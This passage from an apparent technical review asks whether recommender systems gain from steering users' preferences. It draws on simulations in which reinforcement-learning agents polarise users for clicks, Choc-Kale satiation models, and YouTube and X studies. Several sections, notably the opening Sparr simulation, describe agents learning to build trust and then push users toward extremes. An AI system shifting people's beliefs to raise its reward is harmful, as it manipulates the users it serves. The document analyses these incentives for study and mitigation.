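| Trained on clicks on centre and near-centre articles | 0.51 | 23% | Peaks near −0.25 and 0.25, and a smaller one at 0 |

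The agent trained on any click changed beliefs little on average and left fewer people with extreme views. The agent trained on extreme articles changed its users' beliefs a lot. It first showed mildly partisan users articles they agreed with, which built trust, and then switched to extreme ones. It also showed far-left articles to mildly right-wing users, which under the formula pushes them further right. It struggled with centrists, and nearly half of them quit.

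These agents faced the same users, articles and click rule. The reward differed, although the two agents with special rewards also trained for longer. When only clicks on extreme articles count, a moderate user can supply very little reward, while an extremist can supply a lot. Sparr had in effect added reward coupling through the reward function instead of the users, and steering appeared along with it.

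The click rates support the same reading. The agent that polarised its users got 0.59 clicks per recommendation, against 0.60 for the agent rewarded for any click. If extreme users had clicked more, as they did in the user-tampering simulation, 500 recommendations would have been enough for the polarising agent to reach the higher click rate.

The any-click agent's avoidance of extreme articles is weaker evidence. It treated far-left and far-right users like ordinary left-wing and right-wing ones, so they clicked less and left more often. Under the click formula, these users prefer extreme articles, so the agent served them poorly. Only about 7% of users begin in the two extreme categories in Sparr's starting distribution, so neglecting them would reduce the agent's reward only slightly. With more of these users, it might have learned to recommend extreme articles.

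It would also be wrong to treat the thesis as the user-tampering study with reward coupling removed, because too much else changed.

| | Kasirzadeh and Evans | Sparr |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Q-learning with a table | Deep Q-network |
| Recommendations per user | 30 | Up to 500 |
| Choice of content | Three sources | Seven categories |
| Effect of opposing articles | More clicks on the user's own side | Belief moves away |
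| Effect of similar articles | None | Belief moves closer |
| Can users leave? | No | Yes |

Any of these differences might help explain why the any-click agent didn't polarise its users. The risk of losing users, for instance, gives an agent a separate incentive to treat them carefully.

### Why the users still gathered

Sparr's any-click agent changed users' beliefs, which collected around two peaks. Sparr notes that the peaks match those in the starting population and suggests that the agent was reinforcing them. The average distance between users grew, so by that measure the population became more polarised even as extreme views became rarer.

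The belief formula suggests another explanation. When a recommender keeps serving one category, articles on either side of the user pull the user in opposite directions, and these pulls roughly balance at the category's midpoint. The seven midpoints are 0, ±0.29, ±0.57 and ±0.86. The left peak was slightly split in two, as we would expect if some users were moving toward −0.57 and others toward −0.29.

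The hand-written baseline is a clearer case of incidental drift. It always shows the category that has done best so far, regardless of how its articles affect users' beliefs or later clicks. Its users still gathered into seven narrow groups, one for each category.

We can't be as sure about the any-click agent. It was trained to value later clicks, and users at a midpoint are slightly easier to serve, so it may have learned to nudge them there. Retraining it with beliefs held fixed would show whether its choices depended on that effect, but Sparr doesn't report this test. A myopic recommender couldn't plan this way, though its users could still drift, as they did in the circle simulation.

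### Interests that grow without limit

Incidental drift can go much further than the middle of a category. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) works out when a user's interests will become extreme. In its model, a user has a separate level of interest in each item, positive for items they like and negative for items they dislike. Interests are weakly degenerate if, for any distance, they at some point move further than that from where they started. They are strongly degenerate if, for any distance, they eventually stay beyond it.

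Jiang and colleagues study the user separately from the recommender by imagining one item shown over and over. The user's interest in it is weakly degenerate if it always has a chance of rising when above some threshold and of falling when below it. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size, and that interest rise on average by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough and fall on average by at least that amount once it is low enough. Under strong degeneracy, the user's interest eventually grows or falls without limit.

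These conditions describe only the user, and the proof doesn't involve a reward. Runaway interest need not produce extra clicks. Suppose a click raises interest by 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by 0.01. Suppose also that the click probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as interest goes from −1 to 1, and stays constant outside that range. Above 1, interest grows by 0.006 per showing on average, so it can rise forever, but a user with an interest of 100 is no more likely to click than one with an interest of 1.

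Jiang and colleagues' own simulation does reward stronger interest, because the click probability keeps rising with it. The user sees five of 100 items at a time, and interest in each shown item goes up by δ after a click and down by δ otherwise. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps:

- One, called the Optimal Oracle, always showed the five items with the largest δ, and changed interests fastest.
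- Another knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five strongest. It came next.
- Two standard bandit algorithms, which balance trying new items against repeating successful ones, were slower.
- Random recommendations were slowest, but they still changed interests.

Only the Optimal Oracle accounted for how items would change the user. Jiang and colleagues describe it as maximising both long-term clicks and the speed of change. However, it also reduced users' interest in some items and kept showing them, which is a poor way to get clicks. The other recommenders were not designed to change users, but interests under all of them except the random one soon narrowed to about five items.

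In the simulation, whether interest runs to an extreme also depends on the sign of the user's reaction, δ. Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click makes the user less interested, as if bored. Under their rule, interest in those items keeps returning to zero, the point where the user clicks half the time, so the condition for strong degeneracy fails for them. This contradicts their statement that interest in every item will run to an extreme.

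Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down changes that come from the user's own dynamics. The best remedy they found was to keep adding new items, so that no single item appears too often. A steadily growing catalogue stopped the runaway under random recommendations and both bandit algorithms, but not under the two recommenders that had exact knowledge of the user.

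### A user who stays ahead of the prediction

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so knowing that a user likes one thriller doesn't help predict whether they will like another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in a model closer to real recommenders, many of which predict tastes from features that items share. The recommender describes the user by a list of numbers u and each item by a list x, computes a score s = u·x, and predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s). It is more likely to show items with higher scores, and after each response it adjusts u to make its predictions more accurate.

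The user's actual probability of liking the item is a little more extreme than the prediction:

P(like) = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ sets how easily the user is influenced, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted probability of 62% and an actual one of 79%. At a score of 2, where the user already has a firm opinion, the predicted probability is 88% and the actual one is less than a percentage point higher.

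The recommender responds to the gap by raising its estimate, but the user's taste then moves ahead again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that u has no stable resting point if the items differ along every feature and u does not start at exactly zero. On average, u gets longer at every step. They also state that every score grows if the features are uncorrelated, but their published proof of this works only when there are as many items as features.

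In simulations with artificial items, films and songs, predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for items the user liked and towards 0 for the rest. Users with a higher γ changed faster. One test included a rare kind of problematic content that suited the user's initial tastes. The recommender became increasingly likely to show it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Similar but acceptable items served as a bridge to it.

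Each update only improves this recommender's predictions, so it isn't optimized to change the user either. But the result depends on the strong assumption that the user always reacts more strongly than predicted and never gets bored. If users grew tired of high-scoring items, the proof wouldn't apply.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected people who had been shown borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos over a week, and cut the scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of them. Over three weeks, this group saw less of the material than a similar-sized control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, but it suggests that the recommender had been showing these people more of this content than was good even for engagement.

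### What is on offer decides where people end up

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same matching to opinions. It simulates 600 users and 50 content creators with opinions on two topics. Each user's next opinion combines their original opinion, their friends' opinions and the content they have just seen. Creators' opinions also drift towards those of their audiences. The reward is satisfaction, defined as minus the distance between the user's opinion and the content, so a perfect match scores zero whatever the opinion is.

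A greedy recommender, which always offers the closest creators, produced distinct clusters of users around those creators, and the clusters tightened over time. Schüepp and colleagues prove that in a simple case, where users have no friends and creators never change, each user stays with one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's position. Extremists don't yield more reward than moderates here, but users near a creator are easier to satisfy than users between two, much like users at the midpoints of Sparr's categories. The greedy recommender doesn't plan for this advantage, since it uses only the current distance.

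As a remedy, Schüepp and colleagues propose recommending content close to the average opinion of the user's social circle. When the circle included people up to three links away, clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Extending it to six links also reduced clustering, but made users much less satisfied.

Users under a matching recommender move towards the available content, so the catalogue strongly affects where they end up. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with opinions between 0 and 1 and content only at 0 and 1. Users above 0.5 see content at 1, and everyone else sees content at 0. Each recommendation moves the user part of the way towards that content, so two groups that start at 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 end up at opposite extremes.

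Suppose we add a neutral item at 0.5 and keep showing each user the closest item. Everyone in both groups starts within 0.2 of the neutral item, so they all converge on 0.5. The same matching rule now produces consensus instead of polarisation. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) reports a similar result from a more detailed simulation, in which neutral content was effective at reducing polarisation when only a few stances were available.

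### When the measure of fit favours strong opinions

Some formulas for fit yield more engagement from some users than from others. De Pasquale and colleagues model engagement as proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the content's position, x × r. A user at 1 who sees content at 1 produces 1 unit of engagement, while a user at 0 produces none, whatever the recommender shows. Reward coupling is therefore strong in this model, with m(x) = x, but it doesn't explain the polarisation. A recommender maximising engagement would show everyone content at 1 and move both groups to the same end of the opinion scale. The matching rule instead sends half the users to 0, where they produce no engagement.

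Kalimeris and colleagues' score is also a product, so the probability of liking the best item rises with the length of u. In their model, a recommender that planned ahead would have an incentive to speed up the amplification. The circle simulation doesn't create this incentive, because all its preferences have the same length.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, also multiply opinion by recommendation, but use a scale on which neutral is zero and either side can be extreme. Their recommender pays a cost for strong recommendations. If we leave out the model's other terms, engagement from a user with opinion x minus this cost is

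A × x × u − B × u²

where u is the strength of the recommendation, and A and B are weights. The best choice is u = Ax / 2B, which yields A²x² / 4B. A user whose opinion is twice as strong is therefore worth four times as much, even though the recommender has fitted its content to both.

Mariano and Frasca add a penalty on polarisation, P × x². In this simplified case, their condition for a well-behaved system is P > A² / 4B, which means the penalty must exceed the extra reward that stronger opinions bring. Otherwise, the policy that is best by the platform's own measure may no longer keep opinions stable.

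## Which reasons to steer remain when all preferences pay equally well?

The argument that equal click rates make steering unprofitable assumes that the recommender knows the user's preferences, good items don't run out and users don't leave. Real recommenders rarely meet all three conditions, so some reasons to steer remain. Some of these reasons are weak, and others favour changes that most users would want.

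### When the recommender has to learn what a user likes

Suppose a video site has two equally common kinds of user. Football fans click football videos with probability 0.6 and cooking videos with probability 0.2, and cooking fans do the reverse. The best attainable click rate, m(θ), is 0.6 for both. In a session of 30 recommendations, the expected number of clicks is at most 18 under any policy.

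A site that doesn't know which kind of user it has must find out. If it shows three videos of each kind, it can expect 0.4 clicks per video, or 2.4 in total. Showing the user's preferred kind for the remaining 24 steps adds 14.4, for a total of 16.8. This assumes the site identifies the user correctly, but after six responses it would guess wrong about 16% of the time. A site that updates its guess after every response and always shows the likelier favourite still earns about 16.8.

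If football videos turn cooks into football fans, the site can skip the learning and show everyone football. When one video is enough to convert a cook, this earns 0.4 + 29 × 0.6 = 17.8 clicks, one more than learning earns. When conversion takes k videos, the total is 18 − 0.2k, so steering beats learning only if k is below 6. Football fans are worth no more than cooks here, and cooking videos would work equally well if they converted people as easily. The site gains only because it no longer has to find out who likes what.

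This gain has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the preference dynamics, because h recommendations can't earn more than h × m clicks:

gain from steering ≤ h × m − clicks a learner earns when tastes stay fixed

The right-hand side is what the learner loses while finding out the user's tastes, which is 1.2 clicks in the example. It hardly grows with session length, because the learner makes nearly all its mistakes early. With 300 recommendations, the site could get at most 180 clicks, and the learner still loses only a little over one. Under reward coupling, by contrast, every extra recommendation adds to the gain from steering. The ceiling rises if tastes keep changing on their own, since the site then has to keep relearning them, and that would give it a reason to keep people's tastes from changing.

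A recommender may not need to learn much about the user. In the model of *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Liking is the cosine of the angle between user and item, as in the circle simulation. A recommender can therefore draw a user to a mildly liked item by showing it repeatedly. With an update size of 0.1, a score of 0.5 rises to about 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. The total loss, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed amount however long the session lasts. If the recommender doesn't know which items the user likes, it can test one of two contrasting items first, and the loss then grows only with the logarithm of the session length.

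The paper concludes that maximising users' scores is almost trivial when all preferences are equally rewarding, and suggests rewarding recommenders for keeping users near their initial preferences instead. Repeatedly recommending the item closest to the user fails on that measure because the user still drifts towards it. A random mix of items around the user can hold preferences roughly in place if the catalogue is varied enough.

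### When the measurement stays noisy

Learning removes most of the loss only if the recommender gets enough responses. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a recommender that gets one noisy measurement of each user and then chooses between majority and minority content. Users get a benefit of 1 from content that matches their type and 0 otherwise. The recommender's objective is to maximise that benefit, and users' types never change, so the model contains no steering. The "persuasion" in the title refers to Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory of information design that the paper uses for its mathematics.

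If a share α of users belongs to the minority, minority content can make up anywhere from none to 2α of the recommendations, depending on the errors in measuring users' preferences. If the measurement is useless, the recommender shows everyone majority content. The share reaches 2α when the measurement identifies every minority user but also mistakes an equal number of majority users for minority users. With a 10% minority, minority content could then make up 20% of recommendations.

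Haupt also states that the share of users shown minority content can't exceed the minority's share of the population when errors are symmetric between the types. This is true for the bell-curve noise in the paper, but not for all symmetric errors. Suppose 30% of users are in the minority and the measurement identifies either type correctly 80% of the time. The best policy follows the measurement and shows minority content to 38% of users.

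With bell-curve noise, the minority gets worse recommendations. If the two types are one unit apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a 30% minority gets matching content about 72% of the time and the majority about 92%. Both types like their favourites equally, but the recommender serves the majority more accurately because it favours the more common type when the evidence is unclear. If types could change, this gap would work like reward coupling, because turning a minority user into a majority user would raise the rate of good matches from 72% to 92%. The advantage would last until the recommender got better information.

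### When good items run out

Because m(θ) covers only the items a site has available, two equally keen readers can be worth different amounts to the site if it has many items that suit one and few that suit the other.

Suppose readers click a new article on their favourite subject with probability 0.5 and any other new article with probability 0.1. A site has 100 new articles about football and 10 about gardening. In a session of 30 articles, a football fan clicks 15 times on average, and a gardener clicks 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 7 times. If showing the gardener three football articles turns them into a football fan, the site can get 0.3 + 27 × 0.5 = 13.8 clicks. Unlike the gain from skipping the learning, this gain grows with the length of the session, because the site still has only 10 gardening articles.

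A missing kind of content can look like a fact about people. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, opinions run from −1 to 1, but every article is at one end or the other. The probability that a user with opinion o clicks an article at position p is

½ + ½ × o × p

A user at 0 therefore clicks half the time whatever the site shows, while a user at either extreme always clicks an article from their own side. Each article also pulls the user's opinion towards its own position, and the user's original opinion pulls it back. If the two pulls are equally strong, a user who starts at 0 and sees only articles at 1 ends up near 0.5, where the click rate is 0.75.

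With only two article positions, the published formula gives the same numbers as one based purely on distance, 1 − |o − p|/2. The results would differ for a neutral article at 0. A user at 0 would always click it under the distance formula, which would make centrists as valuable as extremists, but would click it only half the time under the published formula. The model contains no neutral articles, so it can't be used to decide which formula is right. Russell's aside about articles for die-hard centrists raises the same question about real news.

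Topics can differ in the quality of their documents as well as in number. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a simulation with 20 topics. The average document is poor in 14 of them and good in the other six. Users start with random interests, so they don't favor the good topics. They choose documents by topic and discover the quality afterwards. Each user has a budget of 200 units of time, and good documents use it up more slowly. A document of quality 3 uses about 0.8 units, while one of quality −3 uses about 7.2.

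Interests shift with what people consume, so the designers expected a recommender to have to choose between serving present interests and nudging users towards better topics. A recommender that chose at random averaged 159.2 units of engagement per session, a myopic one 166.3 and the best long-horizon learner 174.6. The long-horizon learner also recommended better documents, but part of its gain could have come from picking the better documents among those a user already liked. Retraining it with interests held fixed would show how much of the gain came from changing them.

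The researchers also tried a long-horizon version on a small share of YouTube users for three weeks. These users spent more time per session than those served by the existing myopic system. The experiment measured engagement but not interests, so we can't tell whether the recommender changed what anyone liked.

A recommender can also make a catalogue unequal. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) simulated 2,000 users and 80 content providers, who supplied more items when users consumed more of their work. A recommender that always showed the best current matches helped popular providers grow and made others shrink, which left less for users with less common interests. Giving neglected providers a moderate boost raised users' average cumulative benefit from 130.77 to 161.34. Users' interests were fixed, but if they could change, a myopic recommender might create the difference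 in m(θ) that later made steering profitable.

### When some tastes earn more money

Even if customers buy equally often whatever they prefer, a shop has a reason to steer them towards products with higher profit margins. Suppose tea drinkers and coffee drinkers each buy their favourite drink 10% of the time it is recommended and the other drink 2% of the time. The shop makes $1 on each tea and $3 on each coffee. If it recommends tea to a tea drinker 30 times, it makes $3 on average. If it recommends coffee instead, and the first ten recommendations turn the tea drinker into a coffee drinker, it makes $0.60 during the change and $6 from the remaining 20, for a total of $6.60.

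*Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes the trade-off between relevance and profit when customers' tastes stay fixed. In one simulation, ranking items by relevance alone made about $1.30 per user. Moving profitable items up the list increased profit, but only to a point, because people were less likely to buy less relevant items. The paper adds that customers may come to distrust a shop that recommends items for its own benefit. A shop that could change customers' tastes could avoid losing sales by making the profitable items the relevant ones.

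Money from outside can also be a reason to steer. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies a recommender that tries to shift a population's preferences, and compares its problem to balancing advertising money against popularity with current users. Sparr points out that a company could cause such a shift without intending to. If a shop rewards its recommender for sales, the recommender could learn to change what customers want.

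### Chocolate and kale

Users might welcome some of the changes that make them more valuable. The Choc-Kale model in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) has two kinds of item. "Choc", such as provocative or distracting content, gets high engagement at once but makes users less satisfied over time. "Kale" gets less engagement at first but makes users more satisfied.

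The model keeps a running balance of what the user has seen, p, and turns it into satisfaction, s:

p ← βp + 1 after Kale, or βp − 1 after Choc

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

Here β sets how slowly old recommendations fade, and τ sets how strongly the balance affects satisfaction. Expected engagement is s × 8 for Choc and s × 2 for Kale in the published experiment, which uses β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25. Choc therefore gets four times as much engagement at any level of satisfaction, and a myopic recommender shows nothing else. These are the long-run averages that follow from those numbers:

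| Policy | Satisfaction | Engagement per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Always Choc | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Always Kale | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Two Kale, then one Choc, repeated | 0.66 to 0.73 | 2.86 |

The optimal policy is to show Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc once it rises above some threshold. For a user at s = 0.5, showing Kale gets 1 unit of engagement instead of the 4 that Choc would get. But a Choc item at the next step then gets about 4.5 units instead of 3.5 after another Choc, and the benefit fades slowly over later steps.

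This has the same mathematical form as polarising users for profit in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. In both cases, the recommender shows an item that does badly now because doing so raises m(θ) later.

| | Polarising a left-wing user | Choc-Kale |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Click rate for left-wing articles | Satisfaction |
| Best item for now | Left-wing article | Choc |
| Item that raises later reward | Right-wing article | Kale |
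| Initial cost of showing it once | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks | 4 − 1 = 3 units of engagement |

The retraining test can't distinguish making users more satisfied from making them more partisan either. If recommendations had no effect on satisfaction, the best policy would show only Choc, so the test would classify showing Kale as steering. Most people would presumably rather become more satisfied with a service than more partisan, but that judgement isn't part of the reward.

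There is some evidence that satisfaction works roughly this way. Mladenov and colleagues cite a study in which changes to the number and quality of adverts slowly altered how readily people clicked, over several months. They cite another in which more varied recommendations on YouTube led to slow and lasting changes in engagement. This slowness also makes the incentive hard to learn from, because a policy may need tens of thousands of steps to have its full effect, and each recommendation contributes very little to it. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction level, Q-learning's estimates for Choc and Kale became almost indistinguishable over most of the range, and its policies were very poor.

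The remedy was to make the recommender repeat each choice several times, so that the effects of different choices were easier to tell apart. At best, this nearly doubled performance. The method only makes slow effects easier to learn, so it could also help a recommender learn to polarise people when doing so increases its reward.

### When users can leave

A user's value to a site also depends on how long they stay. Suppose that every user clicks the best item with probability 0.4, but that after each recommendation contented users have a 2% chance of leaving and frustrated users a 10% chance. Contented users then see 50 recommendations on average and click 20, while frustrated users see 10 and click 4. A site would have good reason to give up a few clicks to make a frustrated user contented. Sparr's penalty for departures created a similar incentive.

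The direction of steering depends on which users stay longer. If partisans stayed longer than moderates, a recommender could gain by turning moderates into partisans, even if partisans clicked no more often on each recommendation. Equal click rates per recommendation therefore don't rule out reward coupling on a platform that counts total clicks or time.

A recommender's reasons to steer can also depend on why users leave. In an example from *RecSim NG*, satisfaction rises when the best item on offer is better than the best item in the previous offer, and falls when it is worse. A user with low satisfaction eventually stops choosing anything. The example's recommender follows a fixed random policy, but one that learned to keep these users might hold back its best items so that each offer could improve on the last.

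### When people get bored

Several of the earlier simulations assume that repetition leaves interest unchanged or increases it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, assume that people tire of an item and recover when they haven't seen it for a while. Leaving out random noise, the satiation level S of an item changes as

S ← g × (S + 1) if the item was shown, or g × S if it wasn't

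and the reward for showing it is b − λS. Here b is the item's reward when fresh, g is the share of satiation that remains after each step, and λ sets how much satiation matters.

With b = 0.6, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the click rate for an item shown repeatedly falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then 0.45, and eventually to about 0.4. Variety prevents much of the loss:

| Equally good items shown in rotation | Expected clicks in 30 steps |
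|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 17.2 |

Liu and colleagues prove that rotating through items is optimal when the items are identical and there is no noise. Rotation doesn't require planning, because a greedy recommender that always shows the currently best item will also rotate.

When items differ, planning can help. For example, suppose one item is worth 1 when fresh and another is worth 1.75, with g = 0.5, λ = 1 and three steps. A greedy recommender shows the better item twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then gets 1 from either item, for a total of 4. Showing the weaker item second gets 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, because the user's boredom with the better item has time to fade. The recommender gives up 0.25 at the second step so that the user enjoys the third step more. This is steering if θ includes temporary boredom.

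Satiation can also reverse the incentive to narrow people's interests. In the example, a user who likes three items yields almost five more clicks than a user who likes only one, so a recommender might gain from broadening someone's tastes if it could. Whether this protects against polarisation depends on what people tire of. Someone bored with one partisan article may still want another that makes the same case. If the catalogue holds enough of them, a recommender can keep showing that person new articles that all support the same side.

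### Users who resist

Users may also notice that a feed is changing them and use it less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this in a social network. The platform's reward is the average click rate across all users and steps. Users benefit from clicking but are worse off if their opinions end up far from where they started.

A user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their contacts' opinions and, if they click, the recommended content. A reactive user's probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor each time their opinion is further from their original opinion than they will tolerate.

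For example, a user with no contacts might start with an opinion of 0 and click everything at first. Their updated opinion gives a weight of 0.4 to their original opinion, 0.2 to their current one and 0.4 to the content. Each click that leaves their opinion 0.3 or more from where it started halves their click probability. If the platform keeps recommending content at 0.5, the user's opinion approaches 0.25 and they click all 30 items in a session. If it recommends content at 1, every click leaves them past the limit, so the fifth click takes 31 recommendations on average.

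Moving this user too far therefore loses the platform clicks, and a platform that planned ahead would do better to recommend the milder content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a more general result. If a reactive user has no influence on the others, and the content would push that user past the limit when everyone clicks, the user's click probability almost surely falls to zero. Clicking less is also the better choice for users who care enough about keeping their opinions.

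The assumption is strong, because in this model the click probability never recovers, even if the user's opinion returns to its starting point. Ignoring the feed also doesn't fully protect the user, because their contacts may keep clicking. The user's opinion then settles somewhere between its starting point and the views their contacts have picked up from the feed.

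## Do narrow or extreme users really engage more?

Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation factor, p, was not estimated from real clicks, and neither were the differences in β that made some of Carroll and colleagues' simulated users more predictable. Platforms and researchers have plenty of data on who clicks, listens and watches most, but most of it compares different people and doesn't show how one person's engagement changes when a recommender steers them.

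### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that extremism is good for engagement may mean any of three things:

- Extreme content gets more clicks than moderate content.
- People with extreme or narrow tastes click more than other people do.
- A given person would click more after becoming more extreme or narrower in taste.

The simulations assume that people click more after they change. Neither of the other claims implies this, even though both have some support.

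Extreme content often gets more engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite earlier work in which posts got more engagement if they were sensational, moralising, toxic or hostile to the other political side. A field experiment showed that the effect is causal for toxic posts. There are exceptions. In a Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues, people interacted slightly more after the platform showed them less borderline nudity.

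But extreme content could appeal to everyone equally. Suppose moderates and partisans both click an outraged article with probability 0.5 and a calm one with probability 0.3. A recommender would show everyone outraged articles, which might turn some moderates into partisans. That radicalisation would be incidental drift, because the best attainable click rate, m(θ), is 0.5 for both groups and the recommender would gain nothing from the change.

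Comparing different people can also mislead. Suppose a video site has 100 heavy users, who watch 20 hours a week, and 900 light users, who watch 2 hours. Twenty of the heavy users and 45 of the light users are partisans, perhaps because heavy users had more chances to come across partisan channels. Nobody's viewing time depends on their politics. Partisans average 7.5 hours a week and everyone else 3.5, so partisans look about twice as valuable, yet the site would gain no viewing time by converting anyone. Conversely, if partisan channels mostly attracted light users, the averages could hide a real gain from converting people.

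### The heaviest viewers on YouTube

The largest study of political viewing on YouTube found a gap of about this size. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) followed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Each month, the study grouped viewers by the kind of political channel they watched most. Median monthly watch time in the far-right and "anti-woke" groups was up to almost twice that in the left, centre and right groups. Anti-woke channels define themselves mainly by opposing progressive social movements.

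Engagement did not consistently rise with distance from the political centre. Hosseinmardi and colleagues place anti-woke channels between the centre and the right, yet the anti-woke audience watched more than the right-wing audience did. The far-left audience was often too small to analyse. Within four years, median viewing time per anti-woke video roughly doubled, going from well below that for centrist and left-leaning videos to above that for every other category. A change this fast may have more to do with the videos on offer or who was watching than with a fixed link between extremity and attention.

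*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger gap, based on the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. This group watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week, compared with 16 hours for the heaviest viewers of extremist channels and about 12 minutes for all participants.

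Part of this gap comes from the researchers selecting the groups by minutes spent on alternative channels. Someone who watches 29 hours a week could qualify by spending a small share of that time on them, while someone who watches 12 minutes a week could hardly qualify. The heaviest viewers of cookery videos would probably also watch a lot of YouTube. The alternative-channel group is also tiny, at about 20 people (1.7% of the sample).

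Chen and colleagues also had many participants' answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism and racial resentment. Hostile sexism in 2018 strongly predicted viewing in 2020. In their statistical model, expected time on alternative channels rises from 0.4 minutes a week at the lowest hostile sexism score to 383 minutes at the highest. Hostile sexism did not predict time on mainstream news channels, so people with high scores were not simply watching more news of every kind.

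Attitudes changed little between the surveys, with correlations of 0.79 for hostile sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. The 2020 viewers therefore mostly held these attitudes before the study began recording, although earlier recommendations might have helped to form them. Because the long viewing hours came from people who were already resentful, they don't show how viewing changes when someone becomes resentful.

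YouTube's recommender rarely sent newcomers to these channels. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without already subscribing to one of that kind. We would expect many more if the recommender had been profiting by converting people. Either converting people gained it little, or YouTube's 2019 changes to limit such recommendations prevented it from converting them.

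### Following the same people over time

Data on the same people at different times could control for fixed differences between them, such as how much free time they have. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, analysed more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels and found that commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. This is evidence that what people watch changes, but it doesn't show whether those who moved spent more time on YouTube afterwards. Comments also can't account for people who lost interest and stopped commenting.

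Hosseinmardi and colleagues come closer by analyzing binges. They matched people who watched several videos of one political kind in a single session with similar people who never watched more than one per session. After a binge of four far-right videos, people's daily viewing of far-right videos rose by about 31 seconds more than the matched group's, give or take 20 seconds. The increase after anti-woke binges was almost twice as large as for other kinds of content.

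The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people may binge when their interest is already growing. The outcome is also too narrow for our purposes because it leaves out total watch time. Someone who watches 31 more seconds of far-right video a day and 31 fewer seconds of football is worth no more to a site that values users by minutes watched.

The same panel could support a better test, because about 4% of the people in the right-wing group in one month were in the far-right group the next. Comparing how much video of any kind they watched before and after the move would show whether people watch more once their tastes become more extreme. It still wouldn't prove that the new tastes caused any increase, since someone who loses a job might watch more and also switch to different channels.

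### Experiments that change the feed

Randomised experiments deal with that problem, and two recent ones measured both attitudes and engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample contained 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved a combined measure of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

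Attitudes changed and engagement rose, but the experiment can't show that one caused the other. The algorithm chooses posts that people are likely to respond to, so it would raise engagement even if nobody's views changed. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one), so the change in views was not a move towards the extremes in the sense used in the simulations.

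Other participants switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed. Their attitudes did not change, and their engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The smaller fall is consistent with the algorithm having lastingly changed people in ways that made them more engaged, since some of the gain should then survive its removal. A simpler possible explanation is that people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through the algorithm, and following more accounts can keep someone engaged without changing what they like. The two switches also involved different kinds of user, and the margins of error are wide enough that the effects could be equal in size.

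A feed's effect on engagement may also vary with events. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increase engagement in about a third of months. One seven-week experiment might therefore miss the usual effect.

Stray and colleagues tried to make people less polarised with a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants received either one of five alternative rankings or the platforms' own. Some of the alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily active time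 fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

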